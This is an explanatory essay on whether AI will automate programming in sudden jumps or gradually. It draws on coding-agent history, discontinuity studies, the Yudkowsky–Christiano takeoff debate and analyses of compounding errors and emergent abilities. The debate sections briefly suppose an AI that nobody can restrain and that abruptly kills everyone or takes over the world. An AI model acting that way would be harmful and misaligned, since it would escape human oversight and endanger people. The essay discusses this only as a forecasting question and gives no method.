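# Will AI Take Over Programming in Sudden Jumps or Gradually?

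## What would it mean for AI to automate programming, and what counts as a jump?

Programming is writing instructions that a computer can carry out. It is one part of software development, which also includes finding out what people need, deciding what to build, and testing and maintaining the result. Since 2022, AI systems built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code and generate more of both, have done a growing share of this work. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* reports that the AI company Anthropic has said its own model wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its production systems in a recent month. That figure is self-reported, and few workplaces rely on AI as heavily as Anthropic does.

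AI does not reliably build and maintain a complete software product without people. Forecasters disagree about whether that ability will arrive suddenly or gradually, and some of the disagreement is about definitions. "Automate" can mean anything from finishing a line of code to running a company's software for a decade, and "jump" is just as vague.

### From a request to a release

Suppose members of a public library want to renew their loans on their phones without having to call the desk. Before anyone can write the code, someone has to turn that need into a specification, a statement of what the software must do. It would include how many times a member may renew a book and what happens if another reader has reserved it. The next step is design, which includes deciding where to store the number of renewals and which parts of the existing catalogue system to change.

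A developer writes code only after this. Every so often the developer bundles a few related changes, adds a short description and saves them as a *commit*, which anyone on the team can later reverse. The developer also writes tests, small programs that check, for example, that the system refuses to renew a reserved book. When the feature seems to work, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the commits to the main version of the code. Colleagues read it, ask for changes and eventually accept it. The team then packages the main version as a *release*, with a new version number and a list of changes, and issues it to users.

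The work continues after that as maintenance. A phone maker updates its operating system, and the renewal button stops working. The library changes its lending rules. Someone finds a security hole in a component written outside the team. The one developer who understood the reservation logic takes another job.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) divide the middle of this process into a hierarchy of six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with new work on review, coordination and design. Identifying the need and specifying the software come before these layers, and maintenance comes after them, although the economists note that one could add layers for design and for the first idea of a feature.

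### Three generations of tools

The first widely used AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022. It was an autocomplete tool that proposed the next few lines as the developer typed, and the developer accepted them or kept typing. Chatbots followed within months, and developers copied code from them by hand.

In early 2025 several tools turned into *coding agents*. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read and edit several files, run the program and its tests, and use the error messages to revise its work over many steps. Anthropic released one of the best known, Claude Code, in February 2025. The developer describes a task, watches the agent work, approves the changes and remains responsible for fitting them into the rest of the code.

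Agents that work alone arrived soon afterwards. On 19 May 2025 GitHub, the main platform on which developers store and share code, introduced an agent to which developers can assign written tasks, as they would to a colleague. It starts a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request for someone to review. OpenAI's Codex, released the same month, can work on several tasks in parallel. Demirer and colleagues point out that the distinction between working beside a developer and working alone has since become less clear, because Codex and Claude Code can do either. How independently they work depends largely on the size of the task and how closely the developer watches.

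So it took just under three years to get from suggested lines to whole pull requests. But a tool's launch date can be misleading, because the tool may become much more capable later. Gradient Institute places an important change in November 2025, when Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5 and developers found that Claude Code could now build production software fairly reliably, with only partial supervision. Claude Code had launched nine months earlier, so this change came with a new model in an existing kind of tool.

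Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, are among the strongest models at the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in one experiment, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. Only some of the tasks involve code, and none of the models met the standard that the group expects of an employee.

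### Full automation and what falls short of it

Demirer and colleagues give exact definitions for a single layer of the hierarchy. Leaving out their subscripts, the useful input at a layer is

*e* = *B* × *p* + min(*a*, *φ* × *r*)

where *p* is the time that the developer spends doing the work directly, *r* is the time that he or she spends reviewing what the AI has produced, and *a* is the amount that the AI has produced. *B* is the factor by which AI speeds up the developer's own work, and *φ* is the amount of AI output that one unit of review time can clear. Suppose that *φ* is 4 and an agent turns out 20 units of code, while the developer has two hours for review. Then 8 units count and the other 12 are useless until somebody reads them.

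If *B* is above 1, AI *augments* the layer, as autocomplete does for writing code. If *φ* is above zero but finite, AI *partially automates* the layer. Full automation is the limit as *φ* goes to infinity, where everything the AI produces counts and nobody needs to review it. In the paper's mapping, agents that work alone partially or fully automate every layer up to the pull request, but none of the three generations reaches the project or release layers.

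A team could remove humans from the review layer just by no longer reading its pull requests, even if the AI had not improved. A definition of full automation therefore has to require a working product, and it has to cover the stages at both ends of the library story. *Full automation of programming* means that AI can take a stated need and deliver, run and maintain a complete software product with no human doing or checking the work. An *intermediate system* is an AI that does a useful part of software work but falls short of full automation.

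The definition uses the word "can" because a bank might keep human reviewers for legal reasons long after they had stopped finding problems. AI doesn't have to be perfect to meet the definition. Human teams ship bugs and suffer outages, so the sensible standard is the record of a competent team. The definition also allows people to keep stating what they need and changing their minds, as any client does.

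Three cases show how the definition applies. The easiest is a one-off script. A researcher has 400 spreadsheets with dates in different formats and wants one clean table, once. The need is practically the specification, and there is nothing to release or maintain. Current models can do this, and harder things too, from a single request. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that Fable 5.2, when asked, turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, though there seemed to be no public instructions for doing so. The model studied the keyboard's two control apps, worked out from their code how to light each key and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six games that ran on the first try. Jobs like these can meet the definition, but mostly because so many of the stages are missing. Even then, if the researcher has to go through the finished table for misread dates,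 a person is still checking the work.

An app that an agent builds from a detailed specification is harder to classify. Suppose the specification runs to forty pages and settles every screen, rule and error message, and the agent builds an app that passes all the tests. The agent has done an enormous amount of work, but people settled the awkward questions, such as whether a member may renew a reserved book, when they wrote the specification, and nobody has yet run the app for a year. That makes the agent an intermediate system. The prototype operating system is a similar case. The model did far more of the design itself, but a system that boots is still a long way from one that people have trusted with their files. For a small product, the gap may be narrow. Gradient Institute judges that AI could already handle everything in a project like a simple website, with little or no supervision.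 Direct tests of whole-product building could show how far this extends to larger products.

A payment system that has to run for five years is the real test of the definition. During that time, card networks revise their rules, fraudsters change their methods, and the database outgrows its machine. If a connection drops halfway through a transfer, the system must neither lose the money nor send it twice. It also has to be secure, fast under load, lawful, and understandable to whoever repairs it next. A model released in 2026 can't have a five-year record until 2031, so the ability to look after such a system could exist well before anyone could demonstrate it. Simulated years of operation would settle the question only for people who trusted the simulation.

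"The date of full automation" is an imprecise phrase because AI could meet the definition for throwaway scripts years before it does for payment systems.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden advances, describes a usable measure of abruptness in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For a given measure of progress, the size of a jump is the time the newest advance would have taken at the average rate up to the previous data point, minus the time it actually took.

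Suppose researchers keep a fixed list of 100 feature requests and count how many the best AI can deliver unaided. The count is 20 in January 2023, 30 in January 2024 and 40 in January 2025, so it rises by 10 a year. In July 2025 a new model delivers 75. The extra 35 requests would have taken three and a half years at the earlier rate, but they took half a year, so the jump is three years. If the new model had delivered 45, there would have been no jump. There would also have been no jump if the count had stayed at 40 until July 2028 and then risen to 75, however startling that might have felt, because the old trend would have reached 75 by then.

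Choosing the earlier trend to measure a jump against takes judgment. AI Impacts treated a series as a straight line unless it curved upwards, which gives the three years above. Treating the same counts as exponential growth, with a doubling every two years, gives a jump of only about 1.3 years. Sparse or noisy data make the choice harder, so the group reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend. After one jump, the group kept the old rate as its best guess about the future, but after two in a row it accepted that a faster trend had begun. A long run of quick advances therefore stops counting as a series of jumps.

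AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which is about AI that could match people in general, makes two further distinctions that matter for programming. The first is between a jump and an acceleration. If AI helps to improve AI and each step comes a little faster than the last, that is strictly an acceleration, not a jump, though from outside the two might look much the same. The second is between a jump in an existing measure and the first case of something new. If AI ever runs a payment system entirely alone, the number of such systems will go from zero to one on a particular day. By the measure above, that is infinitely many years of progress at once, but the same is true of every new thing, so the group set such cases aside. Full automation is a yes-or-no condition for any given product, so its arrival doesn't show whether progress was abrupt.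 A claim about a jump needs a measure that was already moving, such as the count of delivered requests.

AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it put progress ten years ahead of the previous trend, and large if it put it a hundred years ahead. Those thresholds suit ships and explosives better than coding tools, which went through three generations in less than three years. The group's own example from computer chess is a 2007 jump of a bit over five years, and even a two-year jump would matter to someone choosing a career in software.

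### Ability, use and effect

What a measure tracks matters as much as how it is calculated. *Ability* is what models can do when tested, for example the length of task they complete half the time, called their "time horizon". *Use* is how much work people hand over to them. *Effect* is the resulting change in how much software reaches users, what it costs and how many people earn a living making it.

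Use of AI tools may grow faster than their effect. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Use can also grow while trust falls. Gradient Institute cites a 2025 survey of developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in which adoption of AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, and the share who did not trust the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%.

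In the opposite pattern, ability improves gradually but the effect arrives all at once, which makes this the pattern most easily mistaken for a jump in the technology. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give a small real example in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They marked AI output against the standards that Epoch AI sets for its staff, and the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece had an employee submitted it, so a person had to review and repair each one. The test no longer included making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch had begun to automate that step in its daily work.

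Suppose the quality of such charts had risen by ten points a year, from 60 to 100, where 100 means nobody needs to check them. Even at 90, a person would still have to inspect every chart, because any of them might be bad. The hours staff spend on charts would shrink only a little until the score reached 100, then fall to almost nothing, even though quality had risen at the same rate throughout.

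## Why do some forecasters expect sudden jumps and others gradual progress?

The best-known arguments about sudden and gradual progress in AI cover far more than programming. They concern "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The fullest version is a written exchange from September 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the dangers of advanced AI (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky answered an essay by Christiano section by section, and the two then argued directly. They disagree about how much warning the world will get, and coding assistants were one of the few near-term cases on which they tried to set up a bet.

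### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky had taken the same side thirteen years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, on their shared blog. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished what evolution and people design, such as cats and technologies, from the processes that design them. Designs had improved faster and faster because each one made others possible, but the designers had hardly changed. The human brain has the same parts it had when farming began. An AI that could redesign itself would remove that limit, so he thought past growth rates were a poor guide to what would follow.

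Hanson replied that he relied on well-tested findings about innovation, while Yudkowsky relied on a new theory of his own. Hanson extrapolated from earlier upheavals, and Yudkowsky took him to be forecasting an economy that doubles every month. So "gradual" change in this dispute can still be fast. Hanson also expected enormous change, but he expected it to come from many inventors at once, with no team far ahead of the rest.

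The two debated again on stage in 2011. Afterwards, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that their disagreement came down to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few huge ones remain, the first team to find one might get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought such insights were rare. Research on innovation has found that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and he believed that recent successes in AI owed more to cheaper hardware and the combining of small contributions than to new designs. He also thought a capable AI would need a great deal of specific knowledge, which no single insight could supply.

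Large language models have since provided some support for both men's views. Their ability comes from enormous amounts of text and computing power, much as Hanson expected. But the same training method worked for both essays and code, and in 2021 Yudkowsky cited the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence against Hanson.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano had taken up the gradual side in 2018. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued roughly as follows:

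1. Many people are trying to build highly capable AI, because it would be worth so much.
2. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly capable one would still transform the world, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power.
4. Therefore the world will already be changing fast when the most capable systems arrive.

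The profit motive strengthens the argument for gradual progress. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and profited from it during those six months.

Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also predicted that it would double over eight years before it doubled over two. In 2021 he put world growth at 3–4% a year, at which output takes about 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. So Christiano expected several years of growth at around five times the 2021 rate before anything more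 extreme. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

Although Christiano argued for gradual progress, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022).

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but he doubts that they are just less capable versions of it. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were gliders, not slower powered aeroplanes. A machine can be of little use until it gains one missing ingredient. His favourite example from AI is AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He argues that it added little to existing techniques and yet broke the trend in playing strength.

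Christiano replied that single projects leap forward like this all the time, when the team learns a trick it had missed, but that the best project in a field rarely does because it has already used the easy tricks. He attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory spending money on Go, where individual programmers had previously set the standard. Even then, the jump was worth only a few years of progress. Valuable AI would be different, he argued, because everyone would be spending heavily on it. He estimated that spending on AI research was about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in one year.

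But people in a well-funded field can still neglect the one approach that matters. Yudkowsky's examples are the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was a small part of the world's spending on transport, and AlphaGo, which only one well-funded team was trying to build while other companies spent billions on software. Someone could therefore spend a billion dollars on the right idea before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

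This part of the dispute depends on how evenly investment is spread across the approaches that would work. For coding tools, these approaches seem well covered. Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI released their coding agents within months of one another, and a company with a clear lead would not keep it for long in such a market. This supports Christiano's view, although firms pursuing similar designs could all be overlooking the same approach.

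### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky objects even more strongly to the idea that a slightly worse system has a slightly smaller effect. A project with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may not have 95% of the ability, and it may have almost no effect on the world. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His main example is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but less than 10% of humanity's effect on its surroundings. Early human minds evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and minds of the same design later built nuclear power stations. So a modest change in design can extend an ability to many fields at once. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between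 chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase transformed the planet.

Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering ability, so apes could have stayed one small change away from technology for a very long time. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, and would make such a change as soon as it became available. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the firm finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

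Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He argued that language let humans accumulate discoveries over generations, while chimpanzees had too little culture for this to begin. AI Impacts also questions whether humans owe their success to cleverer individuals or to cleverer groups. If it was groups, the comparison between the species is much less relevant to the design of a single mind or AI model.

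Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims don't matter. Evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape, so there are designs in which a small change produces a large gain in ability, and AI researchers could come across one. He is right that this makes a leap possible, but it leaves open how likely one is when thousands of people are looking for such improvements and selling each partial success. The timescale also complicates both sides' arguments. When Alexander maps the last 500 million years of evolution onto the history of AI since 1955, the roughly seven million years separating chimpanzees from humans shrink to about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but it suggests that a transition with many intermediate stages could still happen very quickly.

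### When progress stays out of sight

AI's abilities could also improve steadily without much visible effect, because laws and habits keep people from using them. Yudkowsky notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time waiting for permission to use it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He expected that a company with world-ending technology could also build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. On this view, the economy looks normal until an AI arrives that nobody can restrain.

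Christiano thought that people would adopt AI faster as it improved. He also doubted that every country would refuse to let AI build factories, solar panels and data centres. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for years to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

A later post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, reaches a conclusion like Yudkowsky's without relying on regulation. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that the AI part can grow smoothly and still be too small to matter until shortly before it takes over. In an invented example, the ordinary part produces 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.05 and grows tenfold every year. Total output goes from 100 to 104, 111, 159 and then 613. It nearly quadruples in the last year, after rising by only 64%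 over the previous four years (counting the year before the series starts). This economy fails Christiano's test even though its AI part grows at a constant rate.

If the AI part only tripled every year, output would double over four years before it doubled within one, and Christiano would be right. So the outcome depends on how steep the smooth curve is. This also means his test measures AI's effect rather than its ability, so a one-year doubling with no slower doubling before it would not by itself show that AI had suddenly become more capable.

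### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides cite history, and both can find examples that support their view. AI Impacts tried to count historical jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020. Researchers gathered suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and readers' suggestions. They then looked for measures with usable historical data and compared each advance with the earlier trend.

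The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a jump of at least a century. The data for many of the earlier trends were too patchy to be sure. When the researchers kept only the clear cases, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had a jump of a century or more. Ten events accounted for all of these jumps.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten. The most dramatic is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean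 liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to do it.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labelling contest, which AlexNet won in 2012 with a result that people often call a breakthrough. The earlier image data covered only two years, though, so that case is weak evidence.

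Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, which people don't want entirely for its own sake. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. Even the atomic bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. This fits Christiano's view that the things people try hardest to improve tend to improve smoothly, though six trends is a small sample.

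How far the 32% applies to AI is open to dispute. AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so it treats the figure as a loose upper limit. Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, instead started from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big jump, and guessed that about four (8%) would survive a stricter check. He made these judgments quickly, mostly from encyclopedia entries. AI Impacts had also studied eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in only three, while Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps.

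These percentages also give the chance of a jump at any point in a technology's history, which may be centuries long. The chance of a jump at a particular stage, such as the last stretch before full automation, is much lower unless something about that stage makes a jump more likely. In AI Impacts' data, a trend had a clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at its earlier rate about once in a thousand years. But Grace noticed that 15 trends had sharply changed their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. So a jump may be a sign that more fast progress will follow.

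The ten-year threshold also makes this record less useful for programming. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret project that spent $1 trillion on a single AI system when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Spending on computation for AI was growing so fast that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump in the AI Impacts study. The record is therefore some evidence against a leap of a century's progress, which hardly anyone expects in programming, but it has almost no bearing on whether a leap of three years is likely.

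Another reader of the same post asked whether gradual progress matters to the people a technology affects. Shipbuilding may have advanced steadily in Europe, but it did not look steady to the Aztecs. A comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that historians of technology can make a sudden jump disappear by choosing which period and measure to use. That is a real danger, but a carefully chosen measure can also make gradual progress look sudden.

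### What the two sides expected of programming

Coding tools face little regulation, so programming is a cleaner test of these views than medicine or transport would be. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on some product's income making a big jump, he would pick one in a lightly regulated field, such as Codex. At the time, Codex was an OpenAI model that wrote code. OpenAI reused the name for the coding agent it released in 2025.

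Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up coding well before any upheaval, though he did not think Codex was useful yet. He expected AI to take years to pass through the range of human skill in most fields. By the time people dropped out of a process altogether, he thought, they would be adding only a little to what the AI produced, so output would not jump when they left. Yudkowsky replied that this was a poor description of how people dropped out of playing Go at the top level.

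Yudkowsky predicted various jumps in Codex's capability and some imitators. But he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stalled for five years, or if it advanced sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

Developers got autocomplete, then chatbots, then agents, and paid for each while it was still far from full automation. That is close to what Christiano described. Full automation has not arrived five years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, so AI has moved gradually through the range of human programming skill so far. The partial tools have also had some effect on the software released. Demirer and colleagues estimate that releases rose by about 30%. That is small compared with the rise in code, but Yudkowsky's account gives little reason to expect early results of this kind in most industries.

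Some progress has also come in visible steps, such as the improvement in Claude Code that came with a new model in November 2025. Christiano had allowed for such steps in 2021. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly inside the companies, while customers would see steps whose size depended on when the companies chose to release models. Testing his view against Yudkowsky's therefore requires repeated measurements of ability, because release dates can't distinguish the two.

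Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered betting on Codex's income. Christiano guessed that it would start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most $320 million after five doublings. Yudkowsky suggested that he should win if the curve was "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure that. If income grew much faster than Christiano guessed, but at a constant rate, he would have underestimated the speed of growth but still been right that it would be smooth.

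Something like that happened in mathematics, where Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on their disagreement. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI a chance of less than 8% of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. According to later posts that link to that one, AI reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025. Readers disagreed about whether the gold met the exact terms, but in substance Yudkowsky was closer. Since he had thought the event twice as likely, a neutral observer who had weighted the two men equally should now give him twice Christiano's weight on such questions. Had no AI won gold, the observer should have given Christiano only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. Christiano added that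 neither of them had thought hard about the contest, so it would be reasonable to update less.

The olympiad result shows that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that progress jumps, since a slightly worse system had appeared a year earlier.

World output has not come close to doubling in four years, but neither man's forecast required it to have done so by now. The years since 2021 can test Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's claims were mostly about the final stage of AI development, while Christiano made claims about the stages leading up to it. When Christiano asked what might exist in ten years without general AI, Yudkowsky's list included a "super Codex", so excellent coding agents that still need supervision are consistent with his view. Christiano complained that a view which allows almost anything until the last moment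 should not get credit for predicting what comes before it. That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, but he could have a poor record and still be right about the final stage.

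## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether progress would jump, but people can also disagree about whether it already has. One quantity can rise steadily while another that depends on it stays flat for years and then rises sharply, and people tend to notice the second. This can happen in programming because small errors compound over long tasks, nearly correct code still fails tests, handing work to an AI is worthwhile only above a certain success rate, and improvements reach developers in batches.

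### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *q*. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the agent finishes it with probability *q*ⁿ. On a 200-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of the time. At 99.5% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 82% of the time. Accuracy on single steps has risen by less than one percentage point, but someone who hands over whole tasks would see a nearly useless agent become a fairly dependable one.

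*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the length of task a model can finish half the time. That length is ln 0.5 / ln *q*, where *q* is the model's accuracy on each step, which gives 69 steps at 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially, even though each halving adds less to single-step accuracy than the one before. Progress could therefore seem to be ending on a test of short tasks just as models become able to finish much longer ones.

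The formula assumes that *q* stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best was wrong more than half the time. Accuracy fell as the exercise went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. The researchers confirmed this by planting errors in the record. The effect persisted in larger models, but not in models trained to reason before answering.

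That training also brought a much larger gain than steady improvement would suggest. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could not complete four steps in one go when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100. So the underlying error rate does not always fall smoothly either.

Repair matters even more for coding agents, which can run tests and read error messages. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes half of its mistakes in time, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and it finishes the 200-step task 37% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it finishes 82% of the time. An agent can therefore go from usually failing at long tasks to usually finishing them without making fewer mistakes.

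Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs on command-line tasks by seven models, mostly from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to a sign of trouble in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The chance to recover was often brief. In one run, the agent failed to enter the right folder at step 2, assumed it had succeeded because no error message appeared, and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23. Outside coding, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted 1,403 errors by agents doing office and web tasks, and the agents fixed 725 of them without help.

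Errors also cluster, so success rises less steeply than *q*ⁿ implies. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests in which the agent had to build on its own code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts. If every project had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 56% of them at least once in four tries, but it completed only 31.9%. Evidently the model handled some projects well from start to finish and repeatedly failed at others. On 38 of the 69 projects, none of the nine models succeeded.

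The philosopher Toby Ord had modelled agents' failures like radioactive decay, with the same risk at every moment. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up that model in February 2026, after a new analysis found that the risk fell during the task for every AI tested. In the revised model, an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *H* is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A constant risk means *k* = 1, but the estimates for AI agents are around 0.6. Ord measures length in human working time. Counting steps instead, the three agents in the 200-step example would finish 27%, 42% and 72% of the time, compared with 13%, 37% and 82% under constant risk. That is a gentler climb, though still a steep one for such small changes in accuracy.

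Falling risk shortens the tasks an agent can do with near-perfect reliability. If the risk were constant, an agent could do tasks 1/69 as long as its time horizon with 99% reliability. With *k* at 0.6, the tasks would have to be less than 1/1,000 as long as the time horizon. Ord warns that the data can't determine the 99% horizon, because another curve that fits equally well gives one 20 times as long as his preferred curve does.

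Software around a model can also reduce errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by having models vote on every move. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a single model would have had almost no chance. Voting is easy in this puzzle because each move has one right answer, but a developer deciding how to store library loans usually has several defensible choices, and the one they pick affects everything built later.

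### Scores that give no partial credit

Researchers argued about a similar effect before coding agents existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as their training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored well above chance. The paper listed dozens of such cases and suggested that further growth might bring more.

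In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created most of these jumps. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.2% of the time. At 50% per digit it gets 3% of answers right, at 70% it gets 17%, and at 90% it gets 59%. On a 100-question test, a model at 30% per digit will usually score zero and seem to have no ability at all.

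They tested this explanation by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic according to how many characters were wrong, and the same answers showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models performed above chance. Many of the claimed jumps had come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. They found that more than 92% of those claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only for an exact match or for ranking the right option first. They also made image-processing models appear to jump by choosing harsh scoring methods.

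Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. They had found that small models assigned higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, and later research supports them.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of different sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting point. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either learned to add the longer numbers or clearly failed to, and this split remained when the researchers used a continuous score. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A laboratory that trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden leap from failure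 to success even though the odds of success had risen smoothly. Both sides of the old dispute are partly right in this case, since the jump in an individual model is real despite the smooth trend.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked models during training. The probability that a model gave to the right next word in a repeated sequence stayed near zero, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The model learned which earlier words to draw on at the same time. When the researchers copied this attention pattern into the earlier version, it gained most of the ability. Probability is a continuous measure, so scoring can't explain this jump. But the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the skills were very narrow.

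*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 language tasks. The other 28 included tasks with sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks with noisy results, no trend or falling scores. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), careful scoring reduces such irregularities but doesn't remove them. Average scores can be easier to predict than individual ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of short programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, although results on individual problems were erratic.

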